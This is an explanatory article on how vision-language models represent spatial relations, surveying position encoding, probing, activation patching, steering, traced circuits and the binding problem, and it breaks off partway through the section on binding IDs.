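# How vision-language models represent spatial relations, and whether they represent a 3D scene

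## How vision-language models process an image, and how their internals are studied

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can show it a photograph, ask "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", and get an answer in words. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to list the steps an answer requires: the model has to work out what the words refer to, find those things in the picture, compare their positions and choose one word. The model learned to do this from examples, not from rules written by programmers, and its procedure is spread over billions of numerical weights. Researchers measure and alter the numbers the model computes while answering to find out how it represents the dog's location, and whether that location is a position in the picture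 or in the room.

### From the picture to the answer

Most open VLMs share one layout. LLaVA-1.5 is one of the simplest examples, so studies of model internals often use it. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder (CLIP), a small connecting network and a language model (Vicuna). The model resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly mix information between vectors, so the final vector for a patch of the dog's ear also reflects what surrounds the ear.

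The connecting network, or projector, converts each of these vectors to the length the language model requires, producing the visual tokens, 576 of them in LLaVA-1.5. Some other models merge neighboring patches to produce fewer tokens. InternVL3.5 begins with 32 × 32 patches and merges each 2 × 2 block into one, leaving 256 visual tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also merges blocks but accepts images of varying size. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 visual tokens, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, so a small cat in the background may take up only one or two of them.

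The model then places the visual tokens in front of the tokens of the question and processes the whole row together. At every position in the row it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $i$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can remain decodable many layers later, whether or not later layers still use it.

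Consider the word "dog" in the question. Each layer contains many attention heads, and Kang and colleagues write the contribution of a single head to an object word as

$$r_{\text{dog}} \leftarrow r_{\text{dog}} + W_{\text{out}} \sum_p \alpha_p W_V x_p, \qquad \alpha_p \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_{\text{dog}}^\top k_p}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $x_p$ is the vector of patch $p$. The head computes a query vector $q$ from "dog" and a key vector $k_p$ from each patch (both of length $d$), and the weight $\alpha_p$ is large where query and key match. If most of the weight falls on the patches that show the dog, the head adds a transformed copy of their contents to the word "dog". Anything in those patches that depends on the dog's place can come along with the rest; Kang and colleagues call the place-dependent part of an object word's activation its spatial ID.

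These models use causal attention, which means that a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Because the image comes before the question, the question cannot affect the visual tokens. Their 576 vectors are identical at every layer whether the user asks about the dog, the cat or the sofa. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) swapped the two objects in the question, which reverses the correct answer, and copied the visual tokens from one run into the other. This had almost no effect on the answer because the visual tokens were the same in both runs. Any step that depends on which objects the user asked about must therefore happen at the question tokens or later, and the visual tokens can hold only a general-purpose description of the image.

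At the last position, the model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. For a left-or-right question, the main measure is the difference logit("left") − logit("right"). If it is positive, the model is more likely to answer "left" than "right".

Newer models depart from this layout, so a mechanism that researchers find in LLaVA-1.5 may not exist in them. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design called DeepStack, in which features from three levels of the vision encoder enter the language model a second time, at its first three layers. Qwen3.5-2B uses ordinary full attention in only six of its 24 layers, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), and the other 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute.

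### How position gets in

Without a position signal, attention does not take the order of the patches into account, so shuffling them would not change how each one is processed. Designers therefore have to add position information, which they do twice.

The vision encoder is the first part of the model to encode position. CLIP learns a vector for each position in the grid of patches and adds it to the embedding of the patch there, so the embedding can carry some information about the patch's row and column as well as its contents. Qwen3-VL's encoder also uses learned position embeddings, resized to fit the image, and combines them with a two-dimensional version of the rotary position embeddings that language models use.

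That rotary code, RoPE, supplies position a second time, inside the language model. Before the model compares a query with a key, it rotates each by angles proportional to the token's position number $m$. In the comparison the two rotations partly cancel and leave only the difference:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R(m_j - m_i)\, k_j$$

$R$ is a matrix of small two-dimensional rotations that turn at different speeds. Ordinary RoPE numbers the patches in one line, row by row, so in a 24-column grid the patch to the right of the dog's ear is one step away and the patch directly below the ear is 24 steps away. *HoPE* (2025) describes this as a distortion of locality and presents multimodal RoPE (MRoPE), introduced by Qwen2-VL, as a response. MRoPE gives each token coordinates for time, height and width, and uses separate parts of the rotation for each coordinate. For two patches of the same image, the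 difference in position becomes $(0, \Delta h, \Delta w)$, where $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w$ are the number of rows and columns between them.

Words have no row or column, but MRoPE must assign them some coordinates anyway. As a result the rotation between the word "dog" and a patch varies with where the patch lies. It would be natural to guess that this offset tells the word where the dog is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether it is any help, and first had to get around an algebraic obstacle. For a word at coordinates $p_x$ and patches at $p_a$ and $p_b$,

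$$R(p_b - p_a) = R(p_a - p_x)^\top R(p_b - p_x)$$

If the rotation between the word and each patch is the same, the right-hand side is the identity, and the patches also lose their offsets from one another. With a single set of coordinates, it is therefore impossible to remove the word-to-patch offsets and keep the patch-to-patch ones. So the researchers used two sets, one for attention between text and image and one for attention within the image, and switched the spatial part of each on and off. The patch-to-patch offsets helped with fine-grained grounding, the task of picking out the right region of a picture. The word-to-patch offsets brought little further benefit and sometimes made results worse.

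*Advancing General Multimodal Capability of Vision-language Models with Pyramid-descent Visual Position Encoding* (2025) reports a cruder test, in which all image tokens sit at the same rotary distance from the question. Perception got worse overall but stayed competitive on coarse-grained tasks. Neither this experiment nor the previous one traces how location information reaches the word "dog", but both are consistent with the idea that it comes mostly from the contents of the visual tokens, with the rotary offset between word and patch playing a small part.

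### Probing, patching and steering

The numbers inside a running model are its activations, and three methods for studying them recur throughout this field.

A linear probe predicts a property from a model's activations with a linear function. For example, a researcher might show the model many photographs that contain a dog, save the residual stream $h$ at the word "dog" in layer 15, and fit weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ predicts the dog's column on the image grid. If the prediction also works on photographs outside the fitting set, the column is linearly readable at that word and layer. But a probe can overstate what the model represents, because a classifier may learn to solve the task on its own, as Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) note in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Fitting a second probe to shuffled labels gives a baseline.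 Testing on objects absent from the fitting set also helps, because the probe then can't rely on where those objects usually appear, such as sofas in the middle.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Take a photograph with the dog on the left and its mirror image, and ask the same question about both. Then run the original again, but at layer 15 overwrite the vector at "dog" with the one from the mirrored run. If the answer moves from "left" to "right", that vector carries something on which the answer depends. Kang and colleagues score such a swap by the share of the full mirror effect that it reproduces:

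$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each $P$ is the score of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored picture. Song and colleagues mainly count cases instead, taking the fraction of pairs in which the patched run prefers the answer that belongs to the transplanted activations. Patching has the merit of inserting values that the model really does produce for some picture. It does not identify which part of the transplanted vector did the work, since everything else in the vector moves with the dog's position.

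Steering is more selective. The researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation during a run, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks how the answer changes. For the dog, $v$ could be the average activation at "dog" when the dog is on the right minus the average when it is on the left. If "right" becomes more probable, the direction has the expected effect. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the model.

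### The linear representation hypothesis and its precedent in text

Probing with a linear predictor and steering with a single vector make the most sense under the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, researchers can read the concept by projecting activations onto that direction and change it by adding a multiple of the direction. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is an empirical claim that can hold for some concepts and fail for others.

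Hernandez and colleagues tested a version of it for relations in text-only models. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a language model has to get from a vector for Miles Davis to the word "trumpet". The full computation $F$ runs through many nonlinear layers. They asked whether one affine map, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector, could stand in for it across all subjects of the same relation:

$$F(s) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

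Here $s$ is the subject's vector at a middle layer and $r$ is the relation. They computed $W_r$ by averaging the model's derivatives on eight examples, and added the factor $\beta$ because the raw derivatives understated the size of the change. They then tested whether the map chose the same next word as the full model for new subjects, which they called faithfulness. They also tested whether running the map backwards gave an edit, $\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$, that turned the output $o$ for "trumpet" into the output $o'$ for "guitar". In practice, they used an approximate inverse.

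Of 47 relations, 48% had a map that recovered the right answer for most subjects. GPT-J, the main model in the study, could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions on that relation more than 6% of the time. Later probing results also vary with the type of fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports best-layer scores from 0.69 for facts about people down to 0.44 for films, on a scale where 1 means the correct answer always ranks first.

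Spatial relations differ from facts like Miles Davis's instrument, which the model stores in its weights. Whether the dog is left of the cat depends on where both animals are in this particular photograph, so a map from the vector for "dog" alone could give the answer only if that vector already contained the cat's position. The work on text still supports a more limited expectation, that each object's position may have its own linear code. If so, comparing two positions could be as simple as subtracting one from the other.

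### Readable, effective, used

Three claims about such a code are easy to confuse. The first is that the code is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover the dog's position from the activations. The second is that editing it is *effective*, meaning that changing the activations changes the model's answer. The third and strongest is that the model *uses* the code, meaning that its ordinary computation, without any editing, relies on it.

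Information can be readable from a model's internals without affecting its output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time for the model to complete. The model ranked the true answer first on only 2% of these prompts. But when the researchers applied the linear map for the relation to the model's representation of the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), the true answer came first 54% of the time.

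Editing information inside a model can have no effect because the model has another copy to use, so a failed edit is poor evidence that the information never matters. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, using Qwen3-VL, which receives its visual features at more than one point. They recoloured a single object in a photograph from red to blue and fed the recoloured version to one entry point while the other kept the original. In the 8B and 32B models, recolouring the main input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object, while recolouring the features that enter at later layers changed none. Those later features still carry usable visual information. In a companion test with striped shapes, later features showing the wrong stripe orientation switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main input was sharp, and 81%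 when it was slightly blurred.

A successful edit also doesn't establish that the model uses the edited representation when it answers unaided. In the study of text relations, edits worked more often than the maps behind them predicted the model's output, for almost every relation. An affine map can evidently be good enough to change the answer as intended without capturing how the model normally reaches it. Edits with random vectors can also change answers. When Kang and colleagues steered eleven VLMs with spatial IDs, a median of between 64% and 65% of answers flipped, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length. The difference is good evidence that the direction matters, but the flips caused by noise show that such experiments need a control.

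To support the claim that the model uses the code, researchers need tests closer to its normal operation. They can remove the code and see whether correct answers become wrong, check whether the model's mistakes coincide with errors in the code, or identify the components that read it.

### What'sUp and COCO-Spatial

Much of the evidence comes from two test sets that Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. What'sUp has 820 photographs, taken by the researchers, in 205 sets of four that show the same objects in different arrangements. Subset A (408 photographs) shows an object on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. Subset B (412) shows one object in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The design guards against guessing the usual arrangement, since a mug is under the table exactly as often as it is on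 it. Besides accuracy on single photographs, the researchers scored pairs of opposites and whole sets of four, giving credit only when a model got every member right.

COCO-Spatial is a larger set of 2,687 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, each with two captions that differ only in the preposition. The researchers kept only images where each named object appears once and fills at least 3% of the picture. The two prepositions are always opposites, such as left and right, because an object in an ordinary photograph can be both above and to the left of another. In the original format, a model picks the best caption, though later studies often turn the captions into questions. People scored an estimated 100% on What'sUp and 97.3% on COCO-Spatial.

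The 18 models tested in 2023 did badly. The best reached 47.8% on What'sUp, where chance is 25%, and 71.0% on COCO-Spatial, where chance is 50%. Those figures are out of date, since Song and colleagues measured 88.85% on What'sUp for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which is not a recent model. It was less consistent, answering both versions correctly in 78.31% of cases when the objects changed places and in 81.03% when the question exchanged their roles.

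Kamath and colleagues also made an early attempt to find linear structure in CLIP's image vectors. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table, added the one for a bowl under the table, and checked whether the result was closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. It was in only 9% of cases, compared with 61% for the same arithmetic with colours. This suggests that CLIP's single vector for a whole image doesn't encode position linearly. But the language model in a VLM receives a separate vector for every patch, and those could still contain position information that the whole-image vector lacks.

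Both test sets define left and right from the viewer's perspective, so a model can answer their left–right questions from the columns of the image grid, without representing depth. In What'sUp, only the front and behind photographs of subset B test the third dimension, and if the camera looks down on a tabletop even slightly, the nearer object also appears lower in the frame. A model could therefore score well on either set using only a two-dimensional map of the image.

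## Circuits traced so far in vision-language models

A circuit is an account of which model components carry out a task and how they connect. Tracing one for a spatial task would help show that a model uses a position code, because it would identify the components that write the code and those that read it. Researchers have worked out a few detailed circuits in small text models. In VLMs, they have traced parts of the circuits for naming, counting and simple sums, but less of those for spatial relations.

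### What a circuit is

Treat every attention head and every MLP in a transformer as a node in a graph. Edges run from each node to the later ones, which can read its output from the residual stream. A circuit is the smallest part of this graph that still performs the task when everything outside it carries the wrong information. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define it as a set of edges, and write the input to a node $v$ during a test as

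$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the stream on the normal input $x$, and $\tilde x$ is a corrupted input that lacks the information the task needs. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) illustrates how researchers test a proposed circuit, using the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They run the model on this sentence but replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with activations from a different sentence. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough for the task, even though it often contains less than 5% of the model's edges. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for this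 task has 26 attention heads with named roles, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

A direction that researchers can read or steer is a weaker finding than a traced circuit. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the picture, so that the visual tokens could depend on it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they found a direction that marks an object's visual tokens as the ones the question is about. Subtracting it from the correct object and adding it to another switched the answers to spatial questions almost every time, and similar edits worked in 60% of counting cases. The experiments didn't identify which heads write the mark and which read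 it. The same is true of the spatial IDs of Kang and colleagues. Much of what is called a "linear circuit" for relational reasoning is a linear code with a causal effect, without a full list of the heads and connections that write and read it.

### Three tests of a complete account

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of GPT-2 small, introduced the criteria researchers still use to evaluate circuits. Here $F(M)$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names in the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ is the same quantity when only the circuit $C$ is intact.

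*Faithfulness* requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. In GPT-2 small the gap was 0.46 on a full-model score of 3.56, or 13%.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. A circuit could be faithful without being complete, because GPT-2 has backup heads that copy names only when the main name movers are disabled, and leaving them out may not lower the circuit's faithfulness score. To catch such omissions, researchers remove a set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and check that $F(C \setminus K)$ stays close to $F(M \setminus K)$. If the full model performs much better, the circuit is missing components.

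*Minimality* requires every component in the circuit to matter. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual check: disable components of the circuit and see whether the model's behaviour changes significantly.

Passing all three tests is hard even for circuits in text-only models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one such circuit, whose 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A larger set of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, but the paper acknowledges that its account is less minimal than a sparse circuit. An account of a spatial judgment in a VLM might also need hundreds of heads, which would make it much harder to read than the 26-head diagram for names.

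### The same task as a picture and as text

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of circuits in VLMs. It examines why VLMs do worse on a picture than on a text with the same content. It tests Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each in picture and text form: counting, arithmetic, recalling facts, judging sentiment and spatial ordering. In the spatial task, the model sees a computer-rendered scene of coloured objects from the CLEVR dataset, or reads a description of the scene, and has to give the colour of the object at a certain position.

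The components in their circuits are attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular token position. There are far too many of these to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated the effect of each patch from gradients:

$$E(u) = \Big|\,(a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\Big|, \qquad k = 5$$

The estimated effect of component $u$ is the product of two factors. The first is the change in $u$'s activation between the original prompt and a second prompt with a different answer. The second is the sensitivity of the logit difference (LD) to that activation, averaged over five inputs interpolated between the two prompts. Two runs and a few gradients give this estimate for every component at once.

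The researchers then kept the highest-scoring components, replaced all others with activations from the second prompt, and measured faithfulness on a normalised scale:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that every component carries the wrong activations. They took the smallest circuit with a score above 0.8, in line with the common target that *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes. That paper also points out that the procedure returns one circuit per dataset and so assumes that the task has a single mechanism. If a model handled "left of" and "above" differently, a mixed set of questions would yield a blend of the two. The score isn't strictly a percentage, either. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer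 Language Models* (2024), which covers text models, scores ranged from 0.07 to 3.48, the latter for a circuit that favoured the expected answer far more strongly than the whole model did.

On average, Nikankin and colleagues' text circuits contained 7% of the components and their picture circuits 15%. The two kinds of circuit had little in common. After a correction for chance, their overlap was 12% at the question tokens, 38% at the last token, and close to zero at the tokens that hold the scene.

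Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers swapped components between the picture and text circuits. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped those at the question tokens or the last token, in either direction. Swapping the components that process the scene lowered faithfulness to the level of a random swap on every task. This suggests that a VLM could handle a question about positions in much the same way whether it has read the scene or seen it, and that what is specific to vision is how it prepares the visual tokens.

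The visual tokens come to resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the question tokens have already received the necessary information from them. Copying the late versions of the visual tokens back into earlier layers raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text. The gains on spatial ordering were smaller, between 0.6 and 4.0 points depending on the model. The shortage of text-like visual tokens in early layers therefore accounts for a modest part of the models' difficulty with positions.

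There is strong evidence that these circuits are faithful, but they are sets of components with no edges between them, and nobody has identified what each head does. They therefore don't explain how the model finds the position in question or reads the colour there.

### Heads that count

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, describe what individual attention heads do when a model counts. They made pairs of synthetic images that differ only in the number of black dots, for example three and five. They patched activations between the paired images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers of 28 heads each) and recorded how often the answer switched to the other image's count.

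Patching the visual tokens switched the answer at layers up to about 15. After that, their influence fell rapidly, and the influence of the prompt's last token rose to a peak at layer 23. The question tokens had almost no influence at any layer. Information about spatial relations seems to take a different route, since *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that it reaches the answer through the text tokens in over 90% of cases.

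Patching the 784 heads one at a time showed that 43 of them (5.5%) clearly affect the count. To see what a head contributes, Che and colleagues built a tool called HeadLens, which maps a single head's output to the form it would have at the final layer and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary entries. For an image with three dots, head 23 in layer 19 attends to the dots, and its top entry is the Chinese character for "three". Head 26 in layer 26 has the same top entry but pays little attention to the image, so it presumably uses information that earlier heads have added. The researchers call the first type routing heads and the second aggregation heads. They also found heads in layer 1 whose outputs correspond to colours and shapes.

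Che and colleagues looked only for the dominant circuits involved in counting, because they consider complete circuits intractable in models of this size, partly due to redundant backup heads. They also trained the model to focus the attention of the heads they identified on the objects. Accuracy on realistic generated images rose from 73.5% to 84.8%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same dots and polygons accounted for 6.3 of the 11.3 points gained. This gain is therefore only moderate support for the head labels.

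Many studies identify "visual" heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of the image, but this score can be unreliable. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied the details of the score on Qwen3-VL-8B. When they read the attention from different token positions in the same data, a median of only 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, whereas two random halves of the data agreed on 96 to 99. Forcing each set of heads to attend to a chosen region of the image steered the answer no better than forcing random heads from the same layers. However, blocking the best sets from attending to the image had a far larger effect than blocking any of 250 random sets. Che and colleagues chose their 43 heads by patching, which avoids part of the problem, but their split between routing and aggregation still relies on where the heads attend.

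### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, because one MLP neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The most recent methods build circuits from learned features instead. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) places this stage after manual patching and automated search. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the feature-based method to a VLM, Gemma-3-4B, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. The method has two main tools.

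The first is the transcoder, a wide, sparse stand-in for an MLP. From the same input $x$ as the MLP, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training pushes $\text{TC}(x)$ towards the MLP's true output. TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries of $z$ to zero, with $k = 48$ in this study. Each entry is a feature, and because so few are active at a time, many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as pictures of planets. To label a feature, researchers look at the images and texts that activate it most. What the transcoder fails to reproduce, $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, enters the circuit as a separate "error node".

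The second tool is the attribution graph, which describes a single run on a single prompt. The researchers record the run and then hold fixed its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the set of active features. With those fixed, the rest of the model is linear, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot \big(d_s^\top J\, e_t\big)$$

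Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, $J$ describes how the fixed layers in between transmit that vector, and $e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read its input. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. The contributions to a target add up exactly to its input, so researchers can trace them back from the output word to the image, discarding the negligible ones. They then group features with similar functions by hand, and the simplified graph is the circuit.

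In one traced example, Gemma is given a photograph of Mars followed by the words "This is the planet" and answers "Mars". Its vision encoder divides the picture into a 64 × 64 grid of patches and pools them into 256 visual tokens. In the language model, these tokens activate visual features, including one for planets in general. The planet feature feeds more specific features in later layers, which converge on a feature that represents both the appearance of Mars and the word. Features that combine images and words in this way appear only from about layer 20 of 34. The combined Mars feature contributes most to the logit for "Mars". The traced circuit also has a side branch in which planet features activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

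To test the account, Yang and colleagues traced a photograph of Earth in the same way. Then, in the Mars run, they suppressed the mid-layer visual features for Mars and activated the corresponding ones for Earth. The later features and the answer both became Earth-related, which is good evidence that the visual features have the effect shown in the graph. However, the researchers intervened on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection, without an overall faithfulness score.

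Given an image of a hand with six fingers, the model answers that there are five. Its graph contains a short path from the image through a feature for both the appearance of a hand and the number five, but no feature for six. The model does have features for groups of three objects elsewhere, so here it seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the vision encoder fails to represent the sixth finger or the language model fails to use that information.

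Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to the same model. They used the transcoder features to find the image patches that matter most for a word in a caption, and removing those patches made the word less likely. As a control, they paired a photograph with a question such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches then changed almost nothing, as expected if the method doesn't attribute outputs to the image by default. They also tried to predict from the shape of the graph whether the model had hallucinated. On 150 examples, the prediction reached an AUC of 0.68 (chance is 0.5), which is too weak for practical use.

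The method takes attention patterns as given, which is a serious gap for spatial questions. A graph for "Is the dog left of the cat?" could show what a head copied from the dog's patches to the word "dog", but not how the head came to attend to those patches. Yang and colleagues also report that, in tasks that require some reasoning, they have trouble distinguishing features that carry out a computation from features that represent its result. In the dog and cat example, the first kind would compare the two positions and the second would represent the answer "left".

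### Edges in the vision encoder

Żukowska and colleagues studied a ViT-B image classifier and an OpenCLIP model, both vision transformers with no language model attached. Their method, Vi-CD, takes each edge in turn, replaces its signal with the one from a corrupted image, and drops the edge if the score for the correct class barely falls. On ViT-B, the remaining circuits recognised their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy.

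Pasting a misleading word onto a picture fooled the OpenCLIP model 39.1% of the time. Steering along the circuit edges that carry this effect cut the rate to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

Vi-CD circuits for the same class, found from different samples of images, shared only part of their edges, with a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as real redundancy and suggest that each class has a distribution of plausible circuits. If they are right, a study that reports a single circuit for a task has found one of several, and two studies can report different parts without either being wrong. Vi-CD circuits explain how the model identifies an object, not how it represents where the object is, so a similar search for the edges that carry position would be a natural next step.

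### Why images make circuits harder to trace

A name in a sentence takes up one or two tokens, but a dog in a photograph may take up dozens, and which ones depends on where the dog is. Circuits with separate components for each position are therefore larger for pictures, which Nikankin and colleagues give as the reason pictures needed 15% of components and texts 7%. Labelling features also takes more computation for pictures because, as Yang and colleagues note, all 256 tokens of an ordinary picture may explain no more about a feature than a single word does. Tracing one graph took them 20 minutes on one H100 processor, but computing the activations needed to label its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours.

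Images also have no natural corrupted version. In text, replacing "Mary" with another name changes one thing and leaves the grammar intact. In an image, there is no single visual token to replace, and blanking out the dog produces a picture unlike anything the model saw in training. Żukowska and colleagues cut out the object and had another model fill in the background, which suits questions about what is present. Che and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their own images. Nikankin and colleagues used a random other example with a different answer, but two random scenes differ in many ways besides the position of one object, so the resulting circuit can include general processing of objects. Mirroring the image swaps left and right, but it moves the dog, the cat and everything else together, so it cannot separate the effect of the dog's position from that of the cat's.

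Transcoders also introduce error. Damianos and colleagues report that theirs leave about 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. This error recurs in all 34 layers, and even a small unexplained part may contain information about position. The early layers are the most worrying, because Yang and colleagues found many features there that hardly ever activate, and say they lack a mature method for extracting low-level visual properties from those layers. An object's place on the image grid could well be such a property.

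### Models and tasks covered

| Study | Models | Tasks | What the circuit consists of | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B, Gemma-3-12B | Five, including spatial ordering | Heads and neurons, no edges | Faithfulness above 0.8 |
| Che and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Counting | Heads | Patching single heads |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Naming, counting, addition | Features and edges, one prompt at a time | Steering and patching in selected cases |
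| Damianos and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Captions | Features and edges, one prompt at a time | Removing patches |
| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Recognising classes | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone |

The VLMs in the table have between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Analyses that only rank heads have covered larger models. *Attention in Space* (2026), for example, includes Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, and reports that heads for spatial and relational reasoning are rarer than heads for other functions.

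Researchers have come closest to tracing a full mechanism for spatial relations in models that are much simpler than a VLM or built for a different purpose. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a vision encoder with one layer and four heads. One head attends mostly to the object on the right and the other three to the object on the left, which lets the model distinguish "A left of B" from "B left of A". *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines the reverse task, generating an image from a description. A few heads carry the relation word to the image tokens, where a word like "above" produces a smooth gradient that is strongest at the top of the image. Later heads use this gradient to place the object.

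For ordinary VLMs, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) proposes a chain based on edits to the position code in the vision encoders of Qwen and InternVL models. In this proposal, the encoder's position code shapes a direction in the visual tokens, and the middle layers of the language model carry that direction to the answer. Separate evidence supports several of the links, but the paper has not tested the whole chain.

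## How features are kept attached to the right object

To answer a question about left and right, a model has to keep each position attached to its object. If it represented "left", "right", "dog" and "cat" with no record of which position went with which animal, it couldn't determine where either animal was. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it also arises for colours and shapes.

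### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a picture contains a red square and a blue circle. A model that stores only "red, blue, square, circle" has no way to answer "Which one is red?", because a picture of a blue square and a red circle would leave it with the same list. Adding up one vector per feature doesn't help, since the order of a sum makes no difference:

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}} = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

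A model could have a separate vector for every combination of features, but 16 colours and 16 shapes already require 256 vectors, and each further attribute multiplies that number. Alternatively, it could keep the features separate and give features of the same object a shared tag.

A single vector for a whole image is especially likely to lose information about which features belong to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that an image's summary token encodes less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects. If an image contains a red square and a blue shape, the visual token for a patch inside the square can hold both "red" and "square". But to answer a question about the square's color, the model still has to use the word "square" to find the right patches and retrieve "red" rather than "blue".

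### Binding IDs in language models

Text-only models face the same problem, and the idea of a shared tag has its best support there. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model adds a vector to each name and each country that identifies the pair:

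$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

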